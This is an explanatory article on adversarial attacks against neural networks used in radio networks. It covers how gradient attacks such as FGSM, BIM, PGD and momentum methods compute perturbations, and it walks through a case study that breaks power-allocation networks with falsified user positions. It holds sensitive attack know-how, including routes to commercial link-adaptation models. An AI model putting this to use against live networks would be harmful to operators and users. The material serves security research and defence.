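# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models in wireless communication

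## Learned models in a radio link and where an attacker can reach them

Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models in wireless communication are small, calculated changes to the inputs of the neural networks increasingly used in radio equipment. These changes make a network give a wrong output, such as the wrong label for a signal, the wrong share of transmit power for a phone, or a beam that points away from its user. Researchers first studied the effect in image recognition, where the standard example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a faint, specially computed pattern is added. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) describe the radio counterpart in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*. An attacker adds a small perturbation to a QPSK signal, which carries two bits per symbol, and the classifier labels it 16-QAM, a format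 that carries four. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and changing the input of an already trained model is called an evasion attack.

Attacks can cause more than wrong labels, because many neural networks in a radio link output quantities. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* that attacks on power allocation often lead to infeasible solutions, meaning settings that break the system's own limits. Whether this matters outside a simulation depends on what each network takes as input and who can alter that input.

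### One transmission from base station to phone

When a base station with many antennas sends a web page to a phone, the radio waves arrive both directly and by reflection off walls, vehicles and the ground. These copies add up, reinforcing or cancelling one another. For one antenna and one narrow slice of spectrum, the combined effect is a single complex number *h*, the channel, which scales the signal and shifts its phase. If the antenna sends *x*, the phone receives *y* = *hx* + *n*, where *n* is noise. Nobody knows *h* beforehand, and it changes whenever the phone or something near it moves.

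To let the phone measure *h*, the base station sends pilots, which are symbols the phone already knows. Dividing the received signal by the transmitted pilots gives a rough estimate, and a more refined method uses the channel's statistics to filter out some of the noise. Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* that these classical methods give interpretable solutions and well-understood guarantees, provided that the assumed statistics describe the real channel. A neural network can instead estimate *h* from the received pilots. It learns the statistics from training examples, so its designers don't have to specify them, and a good estimator can work with fewer pilots, which leaves more airtime for data.

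The base station needs the measurement too, to aim its signal at the phone. If both directions share a frequency, the base station can listen to pilots from the phone. If they use separate frequencies, the phone has to report its channel state information (CSI), which is large. In *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulate a base station with 32 antennas and 256 subcarriers (narrow slices of spectrum), so a full snapshot for one single-antenna phone holds 8,192 complex numbers. A neural network in the phone can compress the snapshot, and a partner network in the base station can rebuild it. Engineers call the pair a two-sided model, because the halves have to match. A one-sided model runs on a single device. One example is a neural network in the phone that predicts how the channel will have changed by the time the base station acts on the report.

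The next step is precoding, or beamforming, which sets the amplitude and phase of each antenna's signal so that the copies arrive at the phone in step. With 64 antennas and equally strong channels, the phone receives up to 64 times the power it would get from a single antenna transmitting with the same total power. At the very high millimetre-wave frequencies, equipment usually picks from a fixed set of beams instead. Trying them all takes time, but a neural network can predict the best beam from measurements of a few.

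The base station also has to divide its power among phones. In massive MIMO, many antennas serve several phones at once on the same frequencies, so more power for one phone means more interference for the others. Each phone's reception depends on its SINR, the power of its own signal divided by the sum of interference and noise. Finding the split that gives the worst-placed phone the best possible SINR is an optimisation problem, which software typically solves by repeated approximation and has to solve again when the phones move. A neural network trained on many solved examples can do this faster, calculating the powers from the phones' positions or channel strengths in one pass.

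Then the base station chooses how much data to load onto the signal, which is known as link adaptation. GeekRadar's *EE says London's 5G downloads got 26% faster* (2026) explains the trade-off. A signal with four distinguishable states carries two bits per symbol and one with sixteen carries four, but the sixteen states are closer together, so noise more easily turns one into another. A second setting, the coding rate, determines how much redundancy is added to help the receiver correct errors. A data rate that is too high forces retransmissions, while one that is too low wastes airtime. A learned model predicts a suitable rate from the phone's reports.

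At the receiving end, the phone undoes the effect of the channel, estimates how likely each bit is to be a 0 or a 1, and passes those likelihoods to an error-correcting decoder. The block error rate (BLER) is the share of data blocks that are still wrong after decoding. A neural receiver combines the steps before the decoder into one network, which maps received samples directly to bit likelihoods. Some researchers also learn the code itself. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes joint source-channel coding, in which a neural network turns the features of an image or other source directly into the transmitted signal. The image can still be recovered over very poor channels, but ordinary digital encryption becomes hard to apply.

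Signal classifiers, like the one that mistakes QPSK for 16-QAM, are separate from this chain. They are used in receivers without prior information about the transmitter's identity or signal format, such as spectrum-monitoring equipment.

Engineers want learned models for more than speed and shorter reports. *Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks* (Shatov, Schieler and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in radio sensing, real environments break the idealised assumptions of classical algorithms, such as Gaussian noise and linearity, and that some tasks have no good explicit model. But learned models depend on their training data. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the most accurate of five CSI compressors, trained on an indoor scene, rebuilt indoor channels with an error of −35.2 dB, about 0.03% of the channel's power. On a factory scene from a different simulator, with no attacker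 involved, the error rose to −5.7 dB, or roughly 27%. Further training on factory data brought it back to −30.3 dB. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the mismatch between simulators, although the indoor-trained model did nearly as badly (−8.8 dB) on an outdoor scene from the same simulator as its training data.

### Evasion, poisoning and jamming

Jamming, the oldest way to disrupt a radio link, means transmitting enough interference that the receiver cannot make out the signal. It works on any receiver, learned or classical, and requires power but no knowledge of a model. An evasion attack adds a perturbation in a computed direction, chosen because the neural network reacts to it most strongly. A perturbation sent by radio also interferes a little, as any added energy does. An experiment on evasion therefore needs a control with random noise of the same power, to test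 whether the computed perturbation does more harm than plain noise.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the model is already faulty when training ends. A mobile network's exposure to poisoning depends on where its training data come from. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues report in *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (2026) that 3GPP, the partnership of companies that writes the mobile standards, assumes offline training today and regards online fine-tuning as a long-term target. If a model kept learning from what phones send it, an attacker could use a phone to corrupt the training data, a route that attackers mostly lack now.

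Evasion attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can calculate how the output responds to each component of the input. Iterative gradient methods such as the Basic Iterative Method depend on this calculation. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no access to the model and usually relies on a surrogate. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who sends queries to the target, records the responses and trains the surrogate to imitate them. The attacker can then use the surrogate's gradients to compute a perturbation that may also work against the target.

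Using a surrogate model is harder in radio than in image classification. Image classifiers often sit behind a public interface that anyone can query, but Adesina and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot query a transmitter's classifier. The attacker has to observe the transmitter's behavior through another radio channel, so the data for training the surrogate are imperfect. A perturbation may also fail to transfer if the target uses frequency-domain features and the surrogate uses time-domain ones.

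White-box results are therefore best read as a worst case, but one that could occur in practice. A determined customer may extract the model inside their own phone. Khan and colleagues also describe a move towards wireless foundation models, large pre-trained networks that engineers adapt to many tasks. An attacker who obtained one of these networks could use it as a surrogate for the models vendors built on it.

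### Three ways in

Base stations act on measurements that phones report, including channel measurements, signal quality and sometimes position. A modified phone can send false values through the normal reporting procedure, without an extra transmitter or a break-in. The report's fixed format allows only coarsely spaced values, so an attacker cannot send arbitrary decimals, and a phone can falsify only its own entry. An experiment that perturbs all users' reports at once therefore assumes either coordinated falsification across the phones or access to the base station's memory, which require very different attackers.

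The attacker can transmit a waveform *δ* that adds to the legitimate signal, so the victim receives *y* = *hx* + *gδ* + *n*, where *g* is the channel from the attacker to the victim. The attacker doesn't need to be part of the wireless network, but controls only the transmitted waveform, not the signal that reaches the neural network.

An attacker with access to data inside the device can add *δ* directly to the model's input. This requires malicious software in the phone or base station, or control of the connection between the radio unit and the processor behind it. It is the strongest assumption about the attacker's access, but also the most common in simulations, because it doesn't require modelling the attacker's channel and gives the cleanest measurement of the model's sensitivity. Someone with that much access could also overwrite the model's output or switch off the transmitter, so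 the only reason to use a small perturbation would be to stay unnoticed. Results of this kind show that damaging inputs exist close to ordinary ones, but not whether an attacker could deliver them.

### What changes when the input is a radio signal

Perturbations to an image are kept small so that the image still looks normal to a person. People don't look at received waveforms, so perturbations sent over the air are limited by power instead, because a transmitter's power is finite and a strong emission is easy to notice and locate. Researchers state the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the perturbation divided by that of the wanted signal, in decibels. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on Wi-Fi fingerprinting, a technique that matches channel measurements to known patterns, which succeeded more than 90% of the time at around −18 dB. At that ratio, the perturbation has about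 one sixtieth of the signal's power. Decibels mean little for a false position report, where the sensible limit is how far a phone could misstate its location without arousing suspicion.

Stealth can still matter, but it means going unnoticed by machines rather than people. Adesina and colleagues review work in which a perturbation fools a classifier at one receiver while the intended receiver still decodes the message with little loss. Some designs limit bit errors, and others preserve the shape of the signal's spectrum. In several of these cases, the "attacker" is the legitimate transmitter, hiding its signal from an eavesdropper's classifier.

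The attacker's channel, represented by the factor *g*, weakens the perturbation and shifts its phase, whereas a digital attack on an image delivers each pixel change exactly as computed. A phase shift of half a cycle can turn a perturbation that pushes the model towards an error into one that pushes it away. To correct for this, the attacker has to know *g* without the receiver's cooperation. An attacker who wants to mislead several receivers at once needs one waveform that works through several different channels, which is easier with more antennas.

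The attacker also has very little time. A 5G base station can revise its schedule every millisecond or faster. To tailor a perturbation to one signal, the attacker must learn that signal, compute the perturbation and transmit in step with the signal, all before it has passed. Researchers are therefore interested in universal perturbations, fixed patterns that the attacker computes in advance to work on many inputs. Timing is easier with a false report, because the phone prepares the report itself and sends it when it is due.

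Finally, radio signals always contain noise. Radio models are normally trained on noisy examples, and noise at the receiver distorts whatever the attacker sends. Adesina and colleagues observe that error correction may then repair some of the damage. A web page may still arrive intact even if the network misreads many individual symbols.

### How far the models have reached live networks

According to Shatov and colleagues, machine learning is mainstream in research on the physical layer, but "practical implementations are mostly still in their infancy". The standards largely bear this out. 3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases, and the accounts by Gao and colleagues and by Ngo and colleagues give this sequence:

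| Release | Learned models in the radio network |
|---|---|
| 17 | General principles |
| 18 | Study of three uses (CSI feedback, beam management, positioning) and a framework for managing models |
| 19 | Binding specifications for one-sided models: beam prediction, CSI prediction, positioning |
| 20 | Trials of joint training for two-sided CSI compression; studies for 6G |
| 21 | First 6G specifications, with the protocol freeze due in December 2028 |

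Ngo and colleagues explain that 3GPP specifies the functions that support the models, such as data collection, model delivery and performance monitoring, but leaves the algorithms to vendors. Because these proprietary models differ between vendors, attackers rarely have white-box knowledge of them, and a single universal attack is less likely to work everywhere. Operators also find it harder to test the models they buy. The framework from Release 18 includes rapid fallback to a conventional method when a model performs badly, which could shorten an attack that causes visible losses but would do less against one that stays within normal variation. The 6G security study had a preliminary attacker model by June 2026, but was still a draft.

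The release table understates how much machine learning is in use, because a vendor can put a neural network inside its own equipment without a change to the standard. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) distinguishes learning that improves an algorithm within one device, which leaves the standard signals and procedures unchanged, from learning that both ends must coordinate, which changes them. Link adaptation is of the first kind, and it has advanced quickly. Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech* reported the world's first field test, on Bell's live network. In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale trials on T-Mobile's live 5G traffic in the United States, with a neural network running on the existing radio hardware. According to an industry analyst's note on IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's June 2026 Mobility Report Highlights + AI impact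 on network traffic* (2026), Ericsson put the software on sale on 11 June in a package that also lists learned positioning and beamforming. SoftBank (2026) announced the first Japanese trial in August.

By late November the British operator EE was using the software commercially across its London network. GeekRadar reports that average downloads there are 26% faster and that spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, is more than 13% higher. A week later Le Monde Informatique's *Bouygues Telecom et Ericsson dopent les débits 5G grâce à l'IA* (2026) reported that downloads were 13% faster on average in a French trial and that a national rollout was planned for 2027.

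These gains are the companies' own figures, and they do not always agree. Ericsson estimates that about 60,000 network nodes run such models, with gains of 20 to 25%. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* compares this with a press report of around 10% for link adaptation at 60,000 base stations, and found no Ericsson document that reconciles the two. Networks that mix equipment from several suppliers are a further obstacle, which the Korean operator SK Telecom raised in *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026). Even so, "infancy" no longer describes link adaptation, though it still fits two-sided CSI compression, which remains under study, and joint source-channel coding, which Liu and colleagues know from prototypes.

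Attack research has mostly studied targets other than link adaptation. The survey by Wang and colleagues concentrates on classifiers and covers areas from modulation recognition to intrusion detection, but not link adaptation. The model in EE's network takes reports about the radio channel and other device data as its input, so an attacker could use false reports to reach a neural network already in commercial service. The published throughput figures don't show how far a false report could change the model's choice of rate, or whether it would harm anyone other than the phone that sent it.

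## How the Basic Iterative Method computes a perturbation

A neural network turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), and a loss function *L* measures how far that output is from the correct one, *y*. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adds a perturbation δ to the input to increase it. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) while keeping the size of δ at or below ε, the perturbation budget.

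That size depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any component of the input, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every component by up to 0.01. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits the total energy of the changes, which the attacker may spread evenly or concentrate in a few components. With either norm, the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, so practical attacks approximate it. Finding a damaging input proves that the model is vulnerable, but if an attack finds none, a better search might still succeed.

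### One large step

The cheapest approximation treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of *x*. In a linear model with weights *w*, a perturbation changes the output by *w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ and so on. The attacker gets the most from an ℓ∞ budget by moving every component the full distance ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. In a real network, the gradient ∇*L*, which lists the slope of the loss along each input component, takes the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

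*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*))

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. The whole attack therefore takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

This crude method works because small contributions add up. If the input has *n* components and the weights have an average magnitude of *m*, the output moves by ε*mn*, which grows with *n* even though no component changes by more than ε. For logistic regression, a linear model with a squashing function on its output, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images after an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

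### Many small steps

The gradient gives the slope at one point only, and by the time the input has moved a distance ε the slope may be different. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with many small ones. They worked on image classifiers and named their procedure the Basic Iterative Method (BIM):

1. Start at the clean input *x*.
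2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Move each component a small distance α in the direction of its sign.
5. Clip: if a component is now more than ε from its clean value, bring it back to that limit.
6. Return to the second step until the chosen number of steps is used up.

In symbols, *x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ))). The clipping is relative to the clean input rather than the previous step, so extra iterations don't enlarge the budget. In the image version, it also keeps each pixel between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For ε = 16 this gives 20 steps, enough to move a pixel to the edge of its allowed range with a few steps to spare.

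A single number is enough to show what the small steps buy. Let the clean input be 0, the budget 0.5 and the loss 3*x* − 5*x*², whose slope is 3 − 10*x*. The slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM goes straight to 0.5, where the loss is 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. BIM with α = 0.1 goes like this:

| Steps taken | *x* | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
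| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 |

BIM stops at 0.3, the top of the curve, because the slope there is zero. FGSM overshot the top and ended partway down the other side, at the same loss BIM reached after one step. With a step size of α = 0.2, BIM would instead alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 indefinitely, at a loss of 0.40.

If the loss is instead 3*x*, the slope is 3 everywhere, BIM needs five steps to reach 0.5, and both methods end with a loss of 1.5. Iteration therefore helps only where the loss curves within the budget, and for sign-based steps the curvature must flip the sign of some gradient entry. With thousands of components this happens easily, because moving one component can change the slope along another.

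Trained networks seem to be nonlinear in the directions that attacks use. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM version fell in different linear pieces. The network was also markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against the linearity explanation from which Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM, though the method still works.

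Iterating can make an attack much more successful. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* by Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), FGSM fooled the image classifier Inception v3 in 72.3% of cases and its iterative version in 100%. But when they tried the same perturbed images on another network, Inception v4, FGSM succeeded in 28.2% of cases and the iterative attack in 22.8%, because repeated steps fit the perturbation closely to the network used to compute it.

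Kurakin and colleagues found a related weakness when they printed their images and photographed the prints with a phone. At ε = 16, this undid 12.5% of the misclassifications caused by FGSM, compared with 40.4% of those caused by BIM. They suspect that iterative methods rely on finer adjustments, which printing and photographing easily destroy. A transmitted perturbation also passes through a radio channel and a noisy receiver before it reaches the network, so the attack that is strongest when applied directly to the network's input may not be the strongest over the air.

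### Random starts and momentum

BIM always starts at the clean input, so every run climbs toward the same local maximum of the loss and may miss a higher one within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can run it repeatedly and keep the perturbation that produces the highest loss. Projection moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it, which for an ℓ∞ budget is the same as clipping.

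In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around one image. The local maxima it found were far apart but had very similar loss values, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, and they acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

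How well PGD finds adversarial perturbations also depends on the loss it maximizes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) re-tested published defences with a version of PGD that needs no hand-tuned settings. This version pushed accuracy below the published figure in 21 of 49 cases with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and in 45 with a different loss.

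The momentum method, from Dong and colleagues, changes the direction of each step. It keeps a running total *g* of past gradients:

*g*ₖ₊₁ = μ*g*ₖ + ∇*L*(*x*ₖ) / ‖∇*L*(*x*ₖ)‖₁

The factor μ sets how much of the past to retain, and dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one steep gradient from dominating the total. The attacker then steps along the sign of *g* instead of the sign of the latest gradient, so a brief reversal of slope no longer reverses the search direction. With μ = 0 the method reduces to BIM. Dong and colleagues set α to ε divided by the number of steps, which keeps the perturbation within the budget without clipping. Their attack on Inception v3 still succeeded every time, and its success rate on Inception v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%. The Inception v4 result matters more to an attacker who has to work from a surrogate, as most radio attackers would.

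### From pixels to radio samples

A received radio sample is a complex number, but the usual attack software works on real numbers. Researchers therefore split each sample into its real and imaginary parts, perturb those, and recombine them. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) perturb 3,584 complex samples at a time (2 antennas × 14 time slots × 128 subcarriers), which the attack handles as 7,168 real numbers.

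The loss also has to change when the network outputs quantities instead of labels. In *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation*, Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022) attack beam-prediction networks by maximising the mean squared error between the predicted beam and the correct one. A loss can also be defined without a correct answer. In *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*, Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2022) maximise the total power that a network allocates in a cell, because the base station cannot carry out an allocation above the transmitter's limit. The choice of loss determines what kind of damage the attacker finds. An attack that maximises total power does not search for the lowest data rate, so its effect on data rates is little evidence of how low they could go.

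BIM can fail to move from the clean input when the loss is squared error. An attacker who doesn't know the correct output may measure the error against the network's own output for the clean input. At the clean input that error is zero, its minimum, so the slope is zero in every direction and BIM never takes a first step. Starting from a random point near the clean input avoids this problem.

The budget changes too, because a limit on transmit power constrains the perturbation's energy (ℓ2), not each sample (ℓ∞). Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step for a linear loss follows the gradient, scaled to length ε, instead of its sign. This one-step version is called the fast gradient method (FGM). The iterative version scales any perturbation longer than ε back to that length, keeping its direction.

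Converting both kinds of budget to a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) makes them comparable. If the signal has unit power and the attacker changes every sample by 0.01, the perturbation's power is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is a PSR of −40 dB. If the attacker instead changes the real and imaginary parts by 0.01 each, the power doubles and the PSR is −37 dB. A paper that gives an ℓ∞ budget therefore has to state whether the limit applies to the magnitude of each complex sample or to its real and imaginary parts separately.

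Saini and colleagues compute the ℓ2 budget ε from ε² = *N* · 10^(PSR/10), where *N* is the number of complex samples and PSR is in decibels. For their 3,584 samples and a PSR of −40 dB, ε is about 0.6. An attacker with this budget could change every sample by 0.01 or a single sample by 0.6. At the same PSR, the ℓ2 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attacker, and many others.

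The PSR does not account for noise on the link. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) adds the perturbation-to-noise ratio, which in decibels is the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation at −20 dB PSR has a tenth of the noise's power. The paper treats perturbations no stronger than the noise as practically imperceptible.

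### Names that do not match the algorithms

Published attacks don't always follow the textbook names. Manoj and colleagues call their strongest attack the "projected gradient descent method" (PGDM), but its equations are those of BIM, which starts at the clean input, steps by α along the sign of the gradient and clips. The PGD of Saini and colleagues starts from random noise scaled up to the full ℓ2 budget. Dong and colleagues call BIM "I-FGSM". Results reported as "PGD" in two papers may therefore come from different searches, so a reader has to check the starting point, the norm and the step size before comparing them.

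Kuzlu and colleagues describe BIM in words as a series of small steps of size α, but their formula mistakenly has ε in place of α. The same error appears in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and in *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024). Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get a poor attack. In the example with loss 3*x* − 5*x*², the first step would go to 0.5 and the second back to 0. The search would keep alternating between them without coming near the peak at 0.3, and the result would depend on whether the number of steps was odd or even. With a linear loss, nobody would notice the error. Kuzlu and colleagues' software may well have used the right step size, since they give it correctly in the text.

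### Random noise as a baseline

Any added energy interferes with a radio signal, so only the damage an attack does beyond that of random noise of equal power is evidence of adversarial fragility. The noise has to match the attack's budget. For their ℓ∞ attack, Manoj and colleagues move each coordinate by +ε or −ε at random, so the noise differs from an FGSM perturbation only in its signs. For an ℓ2 budget, Saini and colleagues draw Gaussian noise and scale it to length ε.

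In a linear model with *n* weights of equal size *m*, a computed perturbation that changes each input by ε shifts the output by ε*mn*. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only ε*m*√*n*, because changes with random signs mostly cancel. The attack's advantage is therefore a factor of √*n*, which is about 85 for the 7,168 real numbers that Saini and colleagues perturb and about 6 for the 40 coordinates that Manoj and colleagues feed to their network. Real networks are not linear and have unequal weights, but the estimate suggests that noise will look more harmful relative to an attack in experiments with few inputs. Without a noise baseline, it is also easiest in those experiments to mistake ordinary sensitivity for an adversarial effect.

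The same arithmetic explains why a radio network trained on noisy signals may still be vulnerable to attack. Random noise seldom points in the harmful direction, so training on it does little to protect the network from a perturbation that does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and two versions trained with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

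Comparing a classifier's performance under attack with its performance under noise alone can show that an attack has stopped working over a noisy channel. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) added simulated channel noise to each perturbation. As the noise increased, a universal perturbation lost its effect until the classifier did no worse than with noise alone, while PGD perturbations remained effective.

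Some researchers have left out the random-noise control. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of an image defence called Sabre, includes a reply to a request for this test. According to the reply, the threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. This is a weak excuse, since an attacker who can add a computed perturbation can also add a random one.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

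If a gradient attack does no better than noise, the network may have no damaging inputs within the budget, or it may have them but its gradients don't lead the attack to them. The second case is called gradient masking. Suppose the software in the one-number example rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 before computing the loss. The loss becomes a step function with zero slope on each step, so BIM stays at the clean input and finds no damage, even though an input of 0.3 still gives a loss of 0.45.

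Rounding is one of several causes of unreliable gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also list randomness inside the model, which makes each gradient noisy, and very long chains of computation, which make gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. To get around rounding, they apply it as normal in the forward pass but leave it out when computing the gradient in the backward pass. In the staircase example, this restores the slope, so BIM can climb to 0.3.

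Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that networks trained to read ballots assigned such high confidence to their answers that, at the limited precision of computer arithmetic, the gradients became exactly zero. In radio, Saini and colleagues traced masking in neural receivers to the error-correcting decoder that follows the network.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, an unlimited budget still leaves some inputs unharmed, random sampling finds damaging inputs that the gradient attack missed, or a larger budget brings no more success. An equal-power noise baseline, run at several budgets, partly checks the last two. But passing all five checks proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test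 Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a defence that passed them although masking was the main source of its apparent robustness. A more convincing test is to attack again in a way that avoids the suspect gradient, using a different loss or perturbations computed on a surrogate model.

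## Power allocation attacked through reported user positions

Power allocation is a convenient first case because the neural networks are small and publicly available, as are their data. Sanguinetti, Zappone and Debbah (2018) introduced these networks in *Deep Learning Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* as a fast replacement for a slow optimisation. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021) attacked them in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, and Manoj and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments in 2022.

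### The optimisation and the networks that replace it

The simulated system has four square cells, each 250 m wide, in a two-by-two grid. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so users near the border receive interference from every side. In the middle of each cell stands a base station with 100 antennas, which has 500 mW to divide among five users. A user who gets power ρ has

SINR = *a*ρ / (Σ *b*ᵢρᵢ + σ²)

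Here *a* is the average strength with which the user's own signal arrives, *b*ᵢ is how strongly the signal sent with power ρᵢ interferes, and σ² is the noise. The sum runs over the signals for all 20 users. The optimiser looks for the powers that

maximise the product of all 20 SINRs, subject to Σρ ≤ 500 mW in each cell.

Maximizing the product of the users' SINRs protects weak users. Two users with SINRs of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while SINRs of 10 and 1 have a larger sum but a product of only 10. Geometric programming, a standard technique, solves the problem, but the software must first compute every *a* and *b* by averaging over many simulated channels.

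Sanguinetti and colleagues realised that the users' positions could replace these averages. Their channel model omits shadowing by buildings, so the average gain depends only on distance, falling by 37.6 dB when the distance grows tenfold. Each cell has its own network, which takes the coordinates of all 20 users (40 numbers) and returns the powers for that cell's five users. A sixth output predicts the total of these powers, which improves accuracy during training. The network does not force the five powers to add up to the predicted total or to stay below 500 mW.

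Manoj and colleagues attacked two versions of the neural network. The smaller has hidden layers of 64, 32, 32, 32 and 5 units and 6,981 trainable parameters, and the larger has hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 128 and 5 units and 202,373 parameters. Both published counts omit the output layer's 36 parameters. They trained the networks on 329,000 user layouts, with the optimiser's powers as the correct answers.

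Sanguinetti and colleagues also trained separate networks for two precoding schemes. Maximum ratio (MR) precoding aims each signal along the user's own estimated channel and ignores the interference this causes elsewhere. Multicell minimum mean square error (M-MMSE) precoding uses all users' estimated channels and gives up some signal strength to suppress interference. M-MMSE performs better but needs much more computation. They found the M-MMSE power allocation easier to learn. The larger network's mean squared error in spectral efficiency was 0.003 with M-MMSE and 0.015 with MR.

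### False positions that break the power limit

Every user finds its position by GPS and reports it to a central processor. The attacker, who knows the network and all the true positions, changes the coordinates before they reach the network. Each coordinate can change by at most ε, so a reported position shifts by at most √2·ε. Manoj and colleagues keep ε below 0.5 m because GPS is typically off by a couple of metres, and a base station could not notice a smaller error.

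The loss is the sum of the five predicted powers in one cell. The attacker increases it with one step (FGSM), 40 clipped steps of 0.01 (BIM), or ten momentum steps. If the sum exceeds 500 mW, the output is infeasible and the attack counts as a success. The success rate is the share of infeasible outputs among 2,000 outputs, from 500 test layouts in each of four cells. Manoj and colleagues checked that every test layout gave a feasible output before the attack, so the rate was zero at that point.

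As a control, they moved each coordinate by the full ε in a random direction. The success rates they give in the text are:

| Network | Precoding | ε | Year | Random | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | MR | 0.3 | 2021 | 2% | 46% |
| Smaller | MR | 0.3 | 2022 | under 2% | 48% |
| Smaller | MR | 0.4 | 2021 | 5% | 67% |
| Smaller | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 2021 | 7% | 63% |
| Smaller | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 2022 | under 5% | 58% |
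| Larger | MR | 0.1 | 2021 | 4% | 47% |
| Larger | MR | 0.2 | 2021 | 9% | 85% |
| Larger | MR | 0.3 | 2022 | 15% | 96% |
| Larger | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 2021 | 8% | 90% |
| Larger | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 2022 | 18% | 91% |

The detailed results in both papers exceed the maximum rates given in their introductions, which are 86% (2021) and 85% (2022). BIM was the strongest method throughout, the momentum method was slightly weaker, and FGSM was weaker still. All the BIM rates are at least five times those for random displacement, so the effect is adversarial and not just sensitivity to wrong positions.

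The larger network was easier to attack than the smaller one, and M-MMSE was easier to attack than MR. On the smaller network at ε = 0.3, BIM succeeded in 85% of cases with M-MMSE, compared with 46 to 48% with MR. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021) suggest that this is because the networks learn the M-MMSE allocation more accurately, so their predicted totals are closer to the 500 mW limit and a smaller perturbation takes them over it. The same reasoning may apply to the larger network, which is also more accurate. In the 2022 tests, random displacement also took it over the limit more often. It may therefore be easier to attack partly because its predicted totals start closer to the limit. The success rate can't distinguish this from greater sensitivity to the input, because it counts a total of 501 mW the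 same as one of 900 mW.

### Transfer between the two networks

Manoj and colleagues also tested black-box attacks. They used one of their networks as a surrogate to compute false positions, then fed those positions to the other. They had trained both networks on the same data, which favours the attacker.

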